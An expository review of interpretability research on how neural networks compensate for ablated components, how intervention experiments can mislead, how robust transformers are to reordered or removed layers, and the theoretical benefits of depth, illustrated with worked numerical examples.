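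The second problem is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In the worked example, setting a to 0 changes b from 0 to 1, and changing b from 0 to 1 while a stays at 1 changes y. Yet setting a to 0 does not change y. So when a decision is described as a sequence of steps, showing that layer 5 affects layer 6 and that layer 6 affects the answer does not establish that layer 5 affects the answer.

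### Compensation in language models

McGrath and colleagues found compensation of this kind in a language model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. Their prompts were 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact collection with the answer left off, such as the sport that Honus Wagner plays professionally (baseball). For each attention and feedforward update at the final position, they measured the direct effect on the score of the model's top answer. They then measured the total effect with resample ablation, replacing the update with values from 15 other prompts.

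They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing an update should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, when they ablated layer 18's attention update, layer 20's attention update contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late feedforward updates, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it by less after an ablation.

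The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was also regular, and at layer 23 a straight line relating it to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But on average the compensation was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablation still gave some signal about which layers mattered.

Earlier researchers had suspected that models learned to cope with missing parts because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because the model they studied coped with missing layers despite being trained without dropout. This puzzled them, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use, and robustness to it seems a waste of parameters.

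Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text from training data, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

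Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The researchers concluded that self-repair probably had no single explanation.

One part of it comes from the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the state smaller, the division shrinks the remaining contributions less than before, so all the remaining scores grow. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

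change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's contribution of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in the score is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% change in the divisor offsets almost two fifths of the loss, even though no later component has changed what it computes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide. This part of the repair looks like a side effect of arithmetic, though they had at first assumed that the models repaired themselves intentionally.

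### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

A total effect can be smaller than the direct effect because another component acts as either a backup or a counterweight. A backup, like b in the worked example, contributes nothing until the main component fails, while a counterweight offsets the main component all the time. If b were −0.7a instead, the unchanged output would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and setting a to 0 would lower it by only 0.3 even though the direct effect of a is 1. The drop would be smaller than the direct effect because b's negative contribution would also disappear, not because b had taken over from a.

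The best-studied case appears to involve both. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, had identified three "name mover" heads that raise the score of the right name. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that lower that score account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. The other compensating heads work differently.

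In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how hard these other heads can be to detect. The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the unchanged model, so no improvement in those measurements would reveal it.

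Their solution is to measure the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the unchanged model. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. Someone still has to choose which components to remove first.

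Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is a counterweight that is always present. They studied true/false questions in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons instead of removing it, using pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron's value unchanged, −1 replaces it with the value from the partner statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two.

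They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line,

contribution = constant + slope × dose,

with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, so they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two further doses fairly well. One component in Gemma-2-9B started out opposing the correct verdict, with a contribution of −2.1, and ended up supporting it at +3.9 once the researchers had reversed the main signal strongly enough. On this account nothing switches on when a component disappears. The same fixed weights respond to a different input.

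This seems right as a description of the mechanism, because an ablation doesn't change any later weights. It is less clear that this description removes the distinction between backups and counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight whenever its slope is negative. In the worked example with x = 1, b equals 1 − a for every a between 0 and 1, so its slope is negative even though b contributes nothing in the unchanged run. Evidence of standing opposition has to come from a negative contribution at full dose, like that of the Gemma component. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven heads in GPT-2 small follow the law with negative slopes, but the slopes alone don't show that these heads were opposing the right name beforehand.

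The difference affects what we can say a component contributed to a decision. If a counterweight always cancels 70% of a component's effect, it makes sense to say that the component's net contribution is the remaining 30%. If a backup was inactive, the main component produced the answer in the actual run, and the ablation shows only that the model could have produced it without that component. McGrath and colleagues also raise this question about responsibility and suggest approaching it through theories of "actual causality", which are meant to identify the causes of a particular event.

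### Effects that depend on the other components

An interchange experiment can start from a clean prompt and copy in one component's value from a corrupted prompt, or start from the corrupted prompt and restore one clean value. These two procedures measure different things. We can see why in an example where two heads jointly decide a score of 0 or 1, and both carry the right signal on the clean prompt but neither does on the corrupted one.

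| How the heads combine | Loss from corrupting one head in the clean run | Gain from restoring one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the loss equals the gain plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. The interaction is −1 in the first row and +1 in the second. A residual network allows such interactions for every component, because the hidden state always carries other information past the component we change. The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it add up in the later layers.

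How much this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both measures and found a correlation of 0.996 between the rankings for a grammar task in which the two prompts differ by one word. For the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when they swapped the names and 0.51 when they changed the prompt more heavily. In GPT-2 medium, the heavier change gave a correlation of only 0.15, so a researcher's list of important heads could depend largely on the direction of the experiment.

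Each direction underrates some heads, so neither is simply correct. Corrupting heads in the clean run gives low scores to backup heads. Restoring heads in the corrupted run gives scores near zero to heads that matter only while others are active. We also can't predict what a group of heads will do by adding up the results for single heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for the name task did more damage than ablating all 144 heads in the model.

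### Where a fact matters and where an edit works

Researchers have also used interventions to look for where a model stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave the model a prompt about a subject, such as a famous building, and added random noise to the initial states of the subject's tokens, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original value of one state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring feedforward updates in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a large effect.

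Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that these feedforward parts store factual associations. They also developed a way to change the weights of one such part so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This worked, which seemed to support their conclusion.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict where edits succeed in their 2023 paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing gives the largest effect for that fact. They found almost no relation between the size of the tracing effect and the success of the edit. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. In one of several variants of the editing task, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

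A simple sum shows how this result is possible. Suppose that y = a + b, where a is 1 and b is always 0. Every intervention on the unchanged network will show that the output comes from a. An engineer who wants y to be 0 can change the formula for a, or can leave a alone and make b equal −1. The second edit works even though b contributed nothing to the original output. The same can happen in a residual network, where every layer adds to the same running total, so later layers can often override what earlier ones have added.

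A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there, so the success of Meng and colleagues' method is weaker support for their claim about storage than it first appears. Tracing doesn't establish storage either. If restoring a state recovers the answer, that state, together with whatever survived the noise, carries enough information to bring the answer back. The information may have come from that layer's weights, or from an earlier layer, with the restored state only passing it on. Tracing shows that the state matters in one run with one kind of disturbance, but claiming that the layer's weights store the fact requires evidence that other weights would not have supplied the same information.

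### States that no input produces

The noise in causal tracing puts the network into states that no text would produce, and less drastic interventions can do this too. In the small comparison network, copying only h1 from the run on the source input (1, 0) into the run on the base input (0, 1) changes the hidden state to (1, 1). No input produces this state, because x1 cannot exceed x2 while x2 exceeds x1. The value of y becomes 2, although two inputs between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. The decision is "different", a normal output that doesn't reveal the impossible hidden state.

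Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying individual coordinates between the states for enough pairs of inputs almost unavoidably produces states outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre, although both original points are natural. Only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem, because each coordinate can vary independently of the others. Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods on real models, and all three produced states that differed measurably from the natural ones.

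Whether an unnatural state matters depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. For example, changing the small network's hidden state from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) gives a state that no input produces, but y = h1 + h2 is still 1. It is safe to use this state to make a claim about y, but not about how much h1 alone contributes.

In a worse case, the intervention produces the expected decision by a route the network never uses. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three ReLU units whose sum is the score for class A. Any positive score means A, and a score of 0 means B. Each class has two natural states. The experimenter adds the average difference between the A states and the B states to each B state, which is a common way to test whether a direction in the hidden state represents a class.

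| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both decisions change from B to A, as the experimenter hoped. But the first changes only because of unit 3, which is never active in a natural state. Someone who looked only at the decisions would think this confirmed their account of how the network recognises A. Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that such a change can also look harmless in one context and alter the decision in another.

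They suggest keeping altered states close to natural ones. One way is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In the example, this makes the change of decision disappear, which exposes the problem. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, which is not a natural state, and the network gives it a score of 0. They also added a penalty for unnatural states to a method that learns which directions to intervene on. On a synthetic task, this reduced the distance from natural states by more than three quarters without making the interventions less accurate. They acknowledge that a smaller distance lowers the risk of using a hidden route but doesn't eliminate it.

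Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the hidden state most, or holding the normalisation fixed. Ahmad and colleagues add that the same ablation changes the hidden state by a different amount for every pair of statements. Zero may be close to the normal value for one input and far outside the natural range for another, so an average of the results can combine the effects of quite different interventions.

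### Moving the input instead

*The Tangled Web They Weave* avoids unnatural states by never overwriting a neuron. It objects that intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so only reproduces the network's wiring. This is a fair objection to experiments that test only whether an effect exists, but it has less force against experiments that measure the effect's size. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer substantially affected only a few later layers, even though the wiring connects every layer to all later ones.

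The alternative is to change the input until the chosen neurons are silent. At each step, the method finds the smallest input change that lowers all the active neurons in the group at the same rate, then runs the unchanged network on the new input. In the comparison network, silencing h1 from (1, 0) means moving the input to (0.5, 0.5). Every hidden state along the way is natural because a real input produces it. The method then tests whether another neuron has changed by more than a set margin.

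However, moving the input also changes things other than the chosen neurons, which Woodward's conditions rule out. The resulting links can even run backwards. In a small hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, *The Tangled Web They Weave* found strong links in both directions between the neuron for a quadrant and the earlier neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates. The later neuron can't affect the earlier ones. The backward link means that any input that silences the later neuron also changes the earlier ones.

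Overwriting a neuron tests what the later layers do with its value, but it may create an unnatural state. Moving the input tests which parts of the network change together on possible inputs, but it can't isolate the effect of one part. The links found by moving the input are also weak evidence of learned structure, because untrained networks with random weights produced sets of links about as large as trained ones. In one of the two designs, five of the twelve sets from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's set for the same quadrant.

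## Does the order of the layers matter?

Many residual networks keep much of their accuracy when researchers swap, skip or shuffle their layers. This is surprising because the order of functions usually matters. For example, doubling 1 and then adding 1 gives 3, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 4. These results make it less obvious that the networks' decisions depend on the sequence of steps.

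### When a swap changes little

Suppose two neighbouring layers of a residual network add the updates F and G to the hidden state h. The two possible orders give:

- F first: h + F(h) + G(h + F(h))
- G first: h + G(h) + F(h + G(h))

When F runs first, G receives h + F(h) instead of h. If F(h) is small, this changes G's update by about DG·F, where DG is the derivative of G, the rate at which its update responds to a change in its input. In the other order, F's update changes by about DF·G. The remaining terms are the same in both orders, so

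(result with F first) − (result with G first) ≈ DG·F − DF·G.

If F(x) = 0.1x, G(x) = 0.1 and the hidden state starts at 1, applying F first takes it to 1.1 and then 1.20, while applying G first takes it to 1.1 and then 1.21. DG is 0 because G is constant, and DF is 0.1. The formula gives 0 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01, which here is exactly the difference. Doubling and adding 1 are the same layers with updates ten times as large (x and 1), and swapping them changes the result by 1, a hundred times as much.

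The difference can also be small because DG·F and DF·G cancel, even if both are large. The table shows why this matters by comparing five ways of running two layers, starting from 1. "In parallel" means that both layers receive 1 and the network adds both updates to it.

| Updates in trained order | As trained | Swapped | In parallel | Second layer removed | Second layer replaced by a copy of the first |
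|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, then 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1x, then 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| x, then x | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Swapping the two doubling layers in the last row doesn't change the result, but the second layer still depends on the first. It adds 2 when it runs after the first layer and only 1 when it receives the original input. A successful swap is therefore not evidence that two layers work independently. In the first row, swapping the layers changes the result, but the second layer adds 1 whatever the first one does, so running them in parallel gives the same result as the trained order.

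### Many paths through one network

An influential explanation of this tolerance comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They rewrite a residual network as a collection of paths of different lengths. The expansion is easiest to see if the updates are linear, so that G(h + F(h)) splits into G(h) + G(F(h)). The output of two layers is then

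h + F(h) + G(h) + G(F(h)).

The four terms correspond to four paths: skipping both layers, through F alone, through G alone, and through both. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, so L layers give 2^L paths. If each layer instead replaces the hidden state, the only path goes through every layer.

Removing a layer from a residual network removes half of its paths but can reduce the output by much less than half. In a network of ten layers, where each layer adds 0.1 times its input, an input of 1 produces an output of 1.1^10, or about 2.59. Of the network's 1,024 paths, the 56 that pass through at most two layers contribute 2.45 of this. Removing one layer eliminates 512 paths but lowers the output only to about 2.36, a loss of about 9%.

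Updates in real networks are not linear, so the terms separate less neatly. The paths are then routes by which the input can affect the output, but we can't simply add up their contributions.

Veit and colleagues tested their view by deleting layers from trained image networks. Residual networks still performed well, even when trained without randomly dropping layers. Convolutional networks (a common design for images) performed poorly if they lacked skip connections, the links that make a network residual. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly. The first layer had also been unusually important in the image networks.

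Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another, as in an ensemble, a group of separate models whose outputs are combined. The small effect of deleting a single layer is weak evidence for this. In the ten-layer example, every update depends on all the earlier ones, but removing any one layer reduces the output by only 9%.

Veit and colleagues also found that in a network with 110 layers, most of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. This helps explain why engineers can train very deep residual networks, but it doesn't show which paths determine a particular answer after training.

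### Shuffling before and after training

Early experiments with reordered transformers used Google's language model BERT, which researchers usually fine-tune, or train further, on examples of a specific task. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, randomly shuffled the 12 layers of BERT-Base and then fine-tuned the whole model on 5,000 examples. The three tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether a text answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. On average, the shuffled models did not do much better than a model fine-tuned from random weights.

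Tamkin and colleagues' result suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining for fine-tuning comes from how the layers work together, rather than from each layer being a good starting point in any position. An order that did relatively well on one task also tended to do relatively well on the others, with rank correlations between tasks of 0.72 to 0.83 over ten shuffles.

A year later, in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) reordered the layers of a model that had already learned its task. They fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's accuracy was 80.14%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Swapping two adjacent layers lowered performance by only 2% on average. Swapping layers that were farther apart generally did more damage, although the model still had 70%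 accuracy after the first and last layers were exchanged.

They also kept some layers in place and shuffled the rest at random, making 100 versions for each number of fixed layers. Accuracy fell steadily as they moved more layers. The median version fell to chance accuracy only when three or fewer of the 12 layers stayed in place. After three more passes through the training data, some versions with at least five fixed layers matched or beat the original model.

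The two studies answer different questions, which is why their results seem to conflict. If we shuffle a trained model's layers and test it immediately, we learn whether the layers' existing functions still work in the new order. If we shuffle first and then train, the functions can change, so we learn whether training can find a good solution from that starting point. For example, doubling and then adding 1 computes 2x + 1. Reversing the steps gives 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2 instead. If training then changes the added constant from 1 to 0.5, the reversed network computes 2(x + 0.5) = 2x + 1, as intended. This recovery doesn't show that the original steps work in either order.

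The amount of training matters too. Zhao and colleagues retrained on about 39,000 examples, nearly eight times as many as Tamkin's group used, and the layers Zhao's group shuffled had already learned the task. A poor result after retraining may therefore mean only that the training was too short or started from poor initial weights.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the tolerance to skip connections. BERT would not train properly without these connections, so the researchers tested small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. Swapping adjacent layers reduced accuracy to chance in a plain network but barely reduced it in a version with skip connections. The networks and task were otherwise similar, which makes the comparison useful, but the networks were far simpler than BERT.

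They go further and suggest that BERT extracts simple features first whatever order its layers run in, which would mean that extracting simple features isn't specific to the layers that normally come first. The experiments don't establish this, because they measured the accuracy of the reordered models, not which features each layer extracted in its new position.

### Removing and reordering layers in larger models

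Much of the later work on larger models has a practical purpose. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, for example, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) pruned whole layers, permanently removing them to make the model smaller. Pruning can show that a smaller model is good enough for some purpose, but it gives only indirect evidence about order because the remaining layers stay in sequence.

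Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in language models without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. This fits the swap formula if each layer of a deeper model makes a smaller change.

Lad and colleagues hypothesise, from these and other experiments on eight models, that language models work in four stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, and the following layers refine features relevant to the task. In the second half of the model, the hidden states become more closely aligned with the vocabulary, and the last layer removes features that would add noise to the prediction. Such a model could tolerate swaps within a stage while still depending on the order of the stages. Swapping adjacent layers doesn't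 test the order of the stages very well, because most adjacent layers would belong to the same stage.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom can add to a canvas or pass it along. They mainly tested Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, without retraining it. They also tested BERT-Large, but its scores are harder to interpret because its standard evaluation includes fine-tuning.

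In each experiment, they left some layers at the beginning and end as they were and changed the middle ones:

- skipping them
- running them in reverse order
- running them in random order, averaged over ten shuffles
- giving all of them the same input and averaging their outputs
- doing the same and feeding the average back through them, three times in all
- replacing them all with copies of the centre layer

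Most of these changes lowered performance gradually as they affected more layers. Random order and the looped parallel version did the least damage, followed by reversing the layers, running them in a single parallel pass, and skipping them. The middle layers were therefore still useful even when their input came from the wrong layer. Copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage and soon brought performance down to chance, so the middle layers can't all be doing the same thing.

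The looped version's results have two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, as a painter might add wheels only once there is a car. The other possibility is that looping makes up for smaller updates. When M layers run in parallel and the network averages their outputs, each update counts only 1/M as much as usual, and looping M times would restore it to roughly full size. The best number of loops did grow roughly in proportion to M, as we would expect if this simpler explanation were right. The single parallel pass changes both the order and the size of the updates, so it is not a clean test of order.

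Scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. They fell less on tests of commonsense and of what a pronoun refers to. In one example, the parallel model had to find the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right calculations but got them wrong, giving 50.50 for three times 16.50 instead of 49.50.

Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers. This is plausible, but the steep decline alone is weak evidence for it. The same tasks also suffered most when layers were skipped, even though skipping keeps the remaining layers in order. Word problems require long written answers that one wrong digit can spoil, so they may be sensitive to any damage. The parallel experiment provides stronger evidence, since GSM8K was the one exception to the gradual decline.

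Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Claiming that transformers in general tolerate reordering would therefore be too strong.

### Replacing a layer and exchanging two

Researchers sometimes call two layers equivalent without saying which test they have in mind. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, distinguishes two tests. Replacement puts a copy of one layer in place of the other, so the network loses one of its original functions. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run. For each test, Garcia measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

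The two tests can give quite different results. For layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, replacement changed the probabilities about six times as much as interchange did. Garcia then used each test to find layers that were similar to another layer, and removed them. The table shows how much perplexity rose after he removed three layers from Qwen3-8B or from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. It also includes results for layers chosen at random and for a method that repeatedly tries removals and keeps the least harmful one.

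| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange test | +10.2% | +40.3% |
| Replacement test | +48.1% | +39.1% |
| Random choice | +17.2% | +40.4% |
| Repeated trial removals | +11.2% | +28.3% |

The choice of test made a large difference in Qwen3-8B, where the replacement test did much worse than chance. It made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B, even though interchange moved the probabilities less than replacement for every pair of adjacent layers. For Llama, neither test was noticeably better than the random choice with three removals, but both were clearly better with five. The advantage for Qwen also depends on how the removed layers are selected. The 10.2% comes from removals within a block of similar layers, while a more spread-out selection gave 15.3%, not far below the random choice.

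Garcia argues that layers that can be swapped must contribute almost independently, so removing one should be fairly safe. The two doubling layers in the first table are a counterexample, because swapping them has no effect but removing one halves the output. Garcia acknowledges that he has no formal guarantee and relies on the pruning results, which support the argument much better for Qwen3-8B than for Llama-3.1-8B. He also reports that interchange never moves the probabilities more than replacement, but in some small models he trained himself, the average ratio of interchange to replacement was above 1.

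As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the effect of removing layers together isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Garcia found that removing layer 3 from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.3%. Removing only layer 2 raised it slightly more, but removing both raised it by 63.2%.

### Bypassing one layer during pretraining

The importance of a layer can change as a model learns. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, followed five language models through pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text. At five points in each run, they bypassed one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and counted how often the model's most likely next token changed. They did not bypass the first or last layer, and they tested the models on general text, mathematics and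 code where possible.

The layers' effects kept roughly the same ranking. Their median rank correlation was 0.906 between neighbouring points in training and 0.675 between the first and last points. The sizes of the effects changed more, and the 20% of layers that changed most typically accounted for about two thirds of the total change.

A bypass can have a larger effect because the missing update is larger or because the later layers respond more strongly to its absence. To separate these causes, Tao and colleagues measured the missing update relative to the hidden state. They then removed only enough of the update to keep the disturbance the same relative size early and late in training, and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

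In six training runs of Pythia-160M, the share of predictions that changed after a bypass rose from 29% early in training to 37% at the end, and the average relative size of the missing update rose from 0.39 to 0.59. But the response to disturbances of equal size fell by about 9%. The layers became more important because they made larger changes, while the rest of the network became slightly less sensitive on average, although its response to the smallest disturbances increased. In a single run of the larger OLMo-2 7B, the size of the updates hardly changed, and bypassing them had less effect as training progressed.

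If bypassing a layer has a small effect, we can't tell from this alone whether the layer does little or the later layers are insensitive to its absence. Tao and colleagues avoid calling this reduced sensitivity "self-repair", because their tests showed no compensation specific to the missing update.

### Merging layers with similar hidden states

If neighbouring layers are as similar as many of these experiments suggest, perhaps a causal account should treat several of them as one step. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) proposes a method, TRACER, that does this. It changes parts of the input, records the outputs of every layer, and compares layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. It then merges consecutive layers with a score close to 1 into one causal node. In a network that recognises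 handwritten digits, TRACER reduced eight recorded outputs to four nodes.

Grouping consecutive layers is legitimate because a composition of functions is itself a function. But Diallo and colleagues also claim, in their Theorem 1, that the whole group is equivalent to its first layer. In the proof, they infer from the similarity of the layers' outputs that the layers are functionally redundant.

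That inference fails for doubling and then adding 1. CKA subtracts the average before it compares two sets of outputs, so adding 1 to every output doesn't change the score. The outputs 2x and 2x + 1 therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, and TRACER would merge the two steps. If the first step alone then replaced the pair, the input 1 would give 2 instead of 3. A network that answers "yes" only when the result exceeds 2.5 would then answer "no" instead of "yes".

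We should also expect high similarity in a residual network. If an update is small, the hidden states before and after it will be similar, even when the update determines which of two close scores is higher.

Experiments on language models also suggest that layers with similar hidden states are not necessarily interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that hidden states were similar throughout the middle layers of Llama2-7B, yet replacing those layers with copies of the centre layer was the most harmful change they tried. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 24.3% if the layers were chosen by CKA similarity and by 17.2% if they were chosen at random.

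Diallo and colleagues offer compression as practical support. They used TRACER to guide the design of a network more than 99% smaller than the original. The smaller network's accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.48%, compared with 99.64% for the original. But they trained it on the original training data, so the result shows that a much smaller network can learn this easy task. It doesn't show that the merged layers in the original network were redundant.

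### Causal order in the original run

Reordering the layers creates a different network, and even if that network works well, the original still has a causal order. In the earlier example of two doubling layers with a starting value of 1, overwriting the first layer's output with 3 changes the second layer's output from 4 to 6, but overwriting the second layer's output leaves the first layer's output at 2. This asymmetry holds even though swapping the layers would give the same answer. Similarly, layer 5 of a trained network can affect layer 6 in a given run, but layer 6 can't affect layer 5, however well the model works with the two swapped.

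A swap does test a more specific claim, that the answer would have been different if the layers had run in another order. If the answer stays the same, that claim is false for that input. An unchanged answer can also count against an explanation that requires the layers to work in a strict sequence. Suppose someone proposes that layer 9 identifies the city a question is about and layer 10 retrieves that city's country. If the model answers equally well with the two layers swapped, either the proposal is wrong or other layers can do the same work.

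A failed swap is weaker support for such a proposal, because swapping gives each layer hidden states unlike those it received in training. The model may fail for that reason even if the two layers' tasks are unrelated. Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem with their repeated centre layer, which pushed the hidden states away from their usual range.

Most of the published results are averages, which can hide the cases in which order matters. If one question in twenty needs two layers to run in sequence, getting all of those questions wrong after a swap lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues summarize their Llama2-7B results mainly by the median of five benchmarks, which stays the same however far the two lowest scores fall. They also describe work by Kim and colleagues (2024), whose pruned models remained worse at factual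 questions and long answers even after retraining.

Averages over text can be just as misleading about single decisions. At the end of OLMo-2 7B's training, bypassing one layer changed the most likely next token at about 13% of positions in general text, averaged over the layers that Tao and colleagues tested. Finding out whether a particular answer depended on the order of two layers requires swapping them on that input. Finding out whether models use successive layers for the successive steps of a question requires separate tests built around such questions.

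## What does depth add, and do trained models use it?

Depth is the number of layers that must run one after another. It limits how many times a network can build on earlier results, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Mathematicians have proved that some functions take far less computation in many steps than in a few. It is less clear whether trained language models use their depth this way.

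### Folding a line ten times

The standard example is a small function of one number between 0 and 1:

m(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

The function m(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Its graph has two straight pieces, and computing it takes two ReLU units. Applying m again gives m(m(x)), which rises and falls twice because m(x) passes through the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so applying m k times gives 2^k pieces.

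A single hidden layer can't produce bends this quickly. Each ReLU unit changes slope at one point, and the output is a weighted sum of the units, so N units give at most N + 1 linear pieces.

| Compositions of m | Straight pieces | Units in the deep network | Units needed in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | at least 1,023 |
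| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | at least 1,048,575 |

The general argument comes from Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. Adding a function with *a* pieces to one with *b* pieces, as a wider layer does, gives at most *a* + *b* pieces, whereas composing them, as an extra layer does, can give as many as *ab*.

A small shallow network can't even roughly approximate this function. Suppose we place 1,024 evenly spaced points along the line, give them alternating labels, and classify each point by whether the network's output is at least 1/2. Ten compositions of m label every point correctly. Telgarsky proves that a function with t pieces gets at least (n − 4t)/(3n) of n such points wrong. If we put the same 20 units in one layer, t is at most 21, so the network gets at least 940/3,072 (about 31%) of the points wrong, compared with half for random guessing.

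The gap also exists for networks with more than one hidden layer. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) states a later theorem by Telgarsky (2016), in which the deep network has 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units. A network with at most k layers can't approximate this deep network well unless its number of units grows roughly as 2^k. In the version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a shallower network with too few units has an average error of at least 1/32 over the interval.

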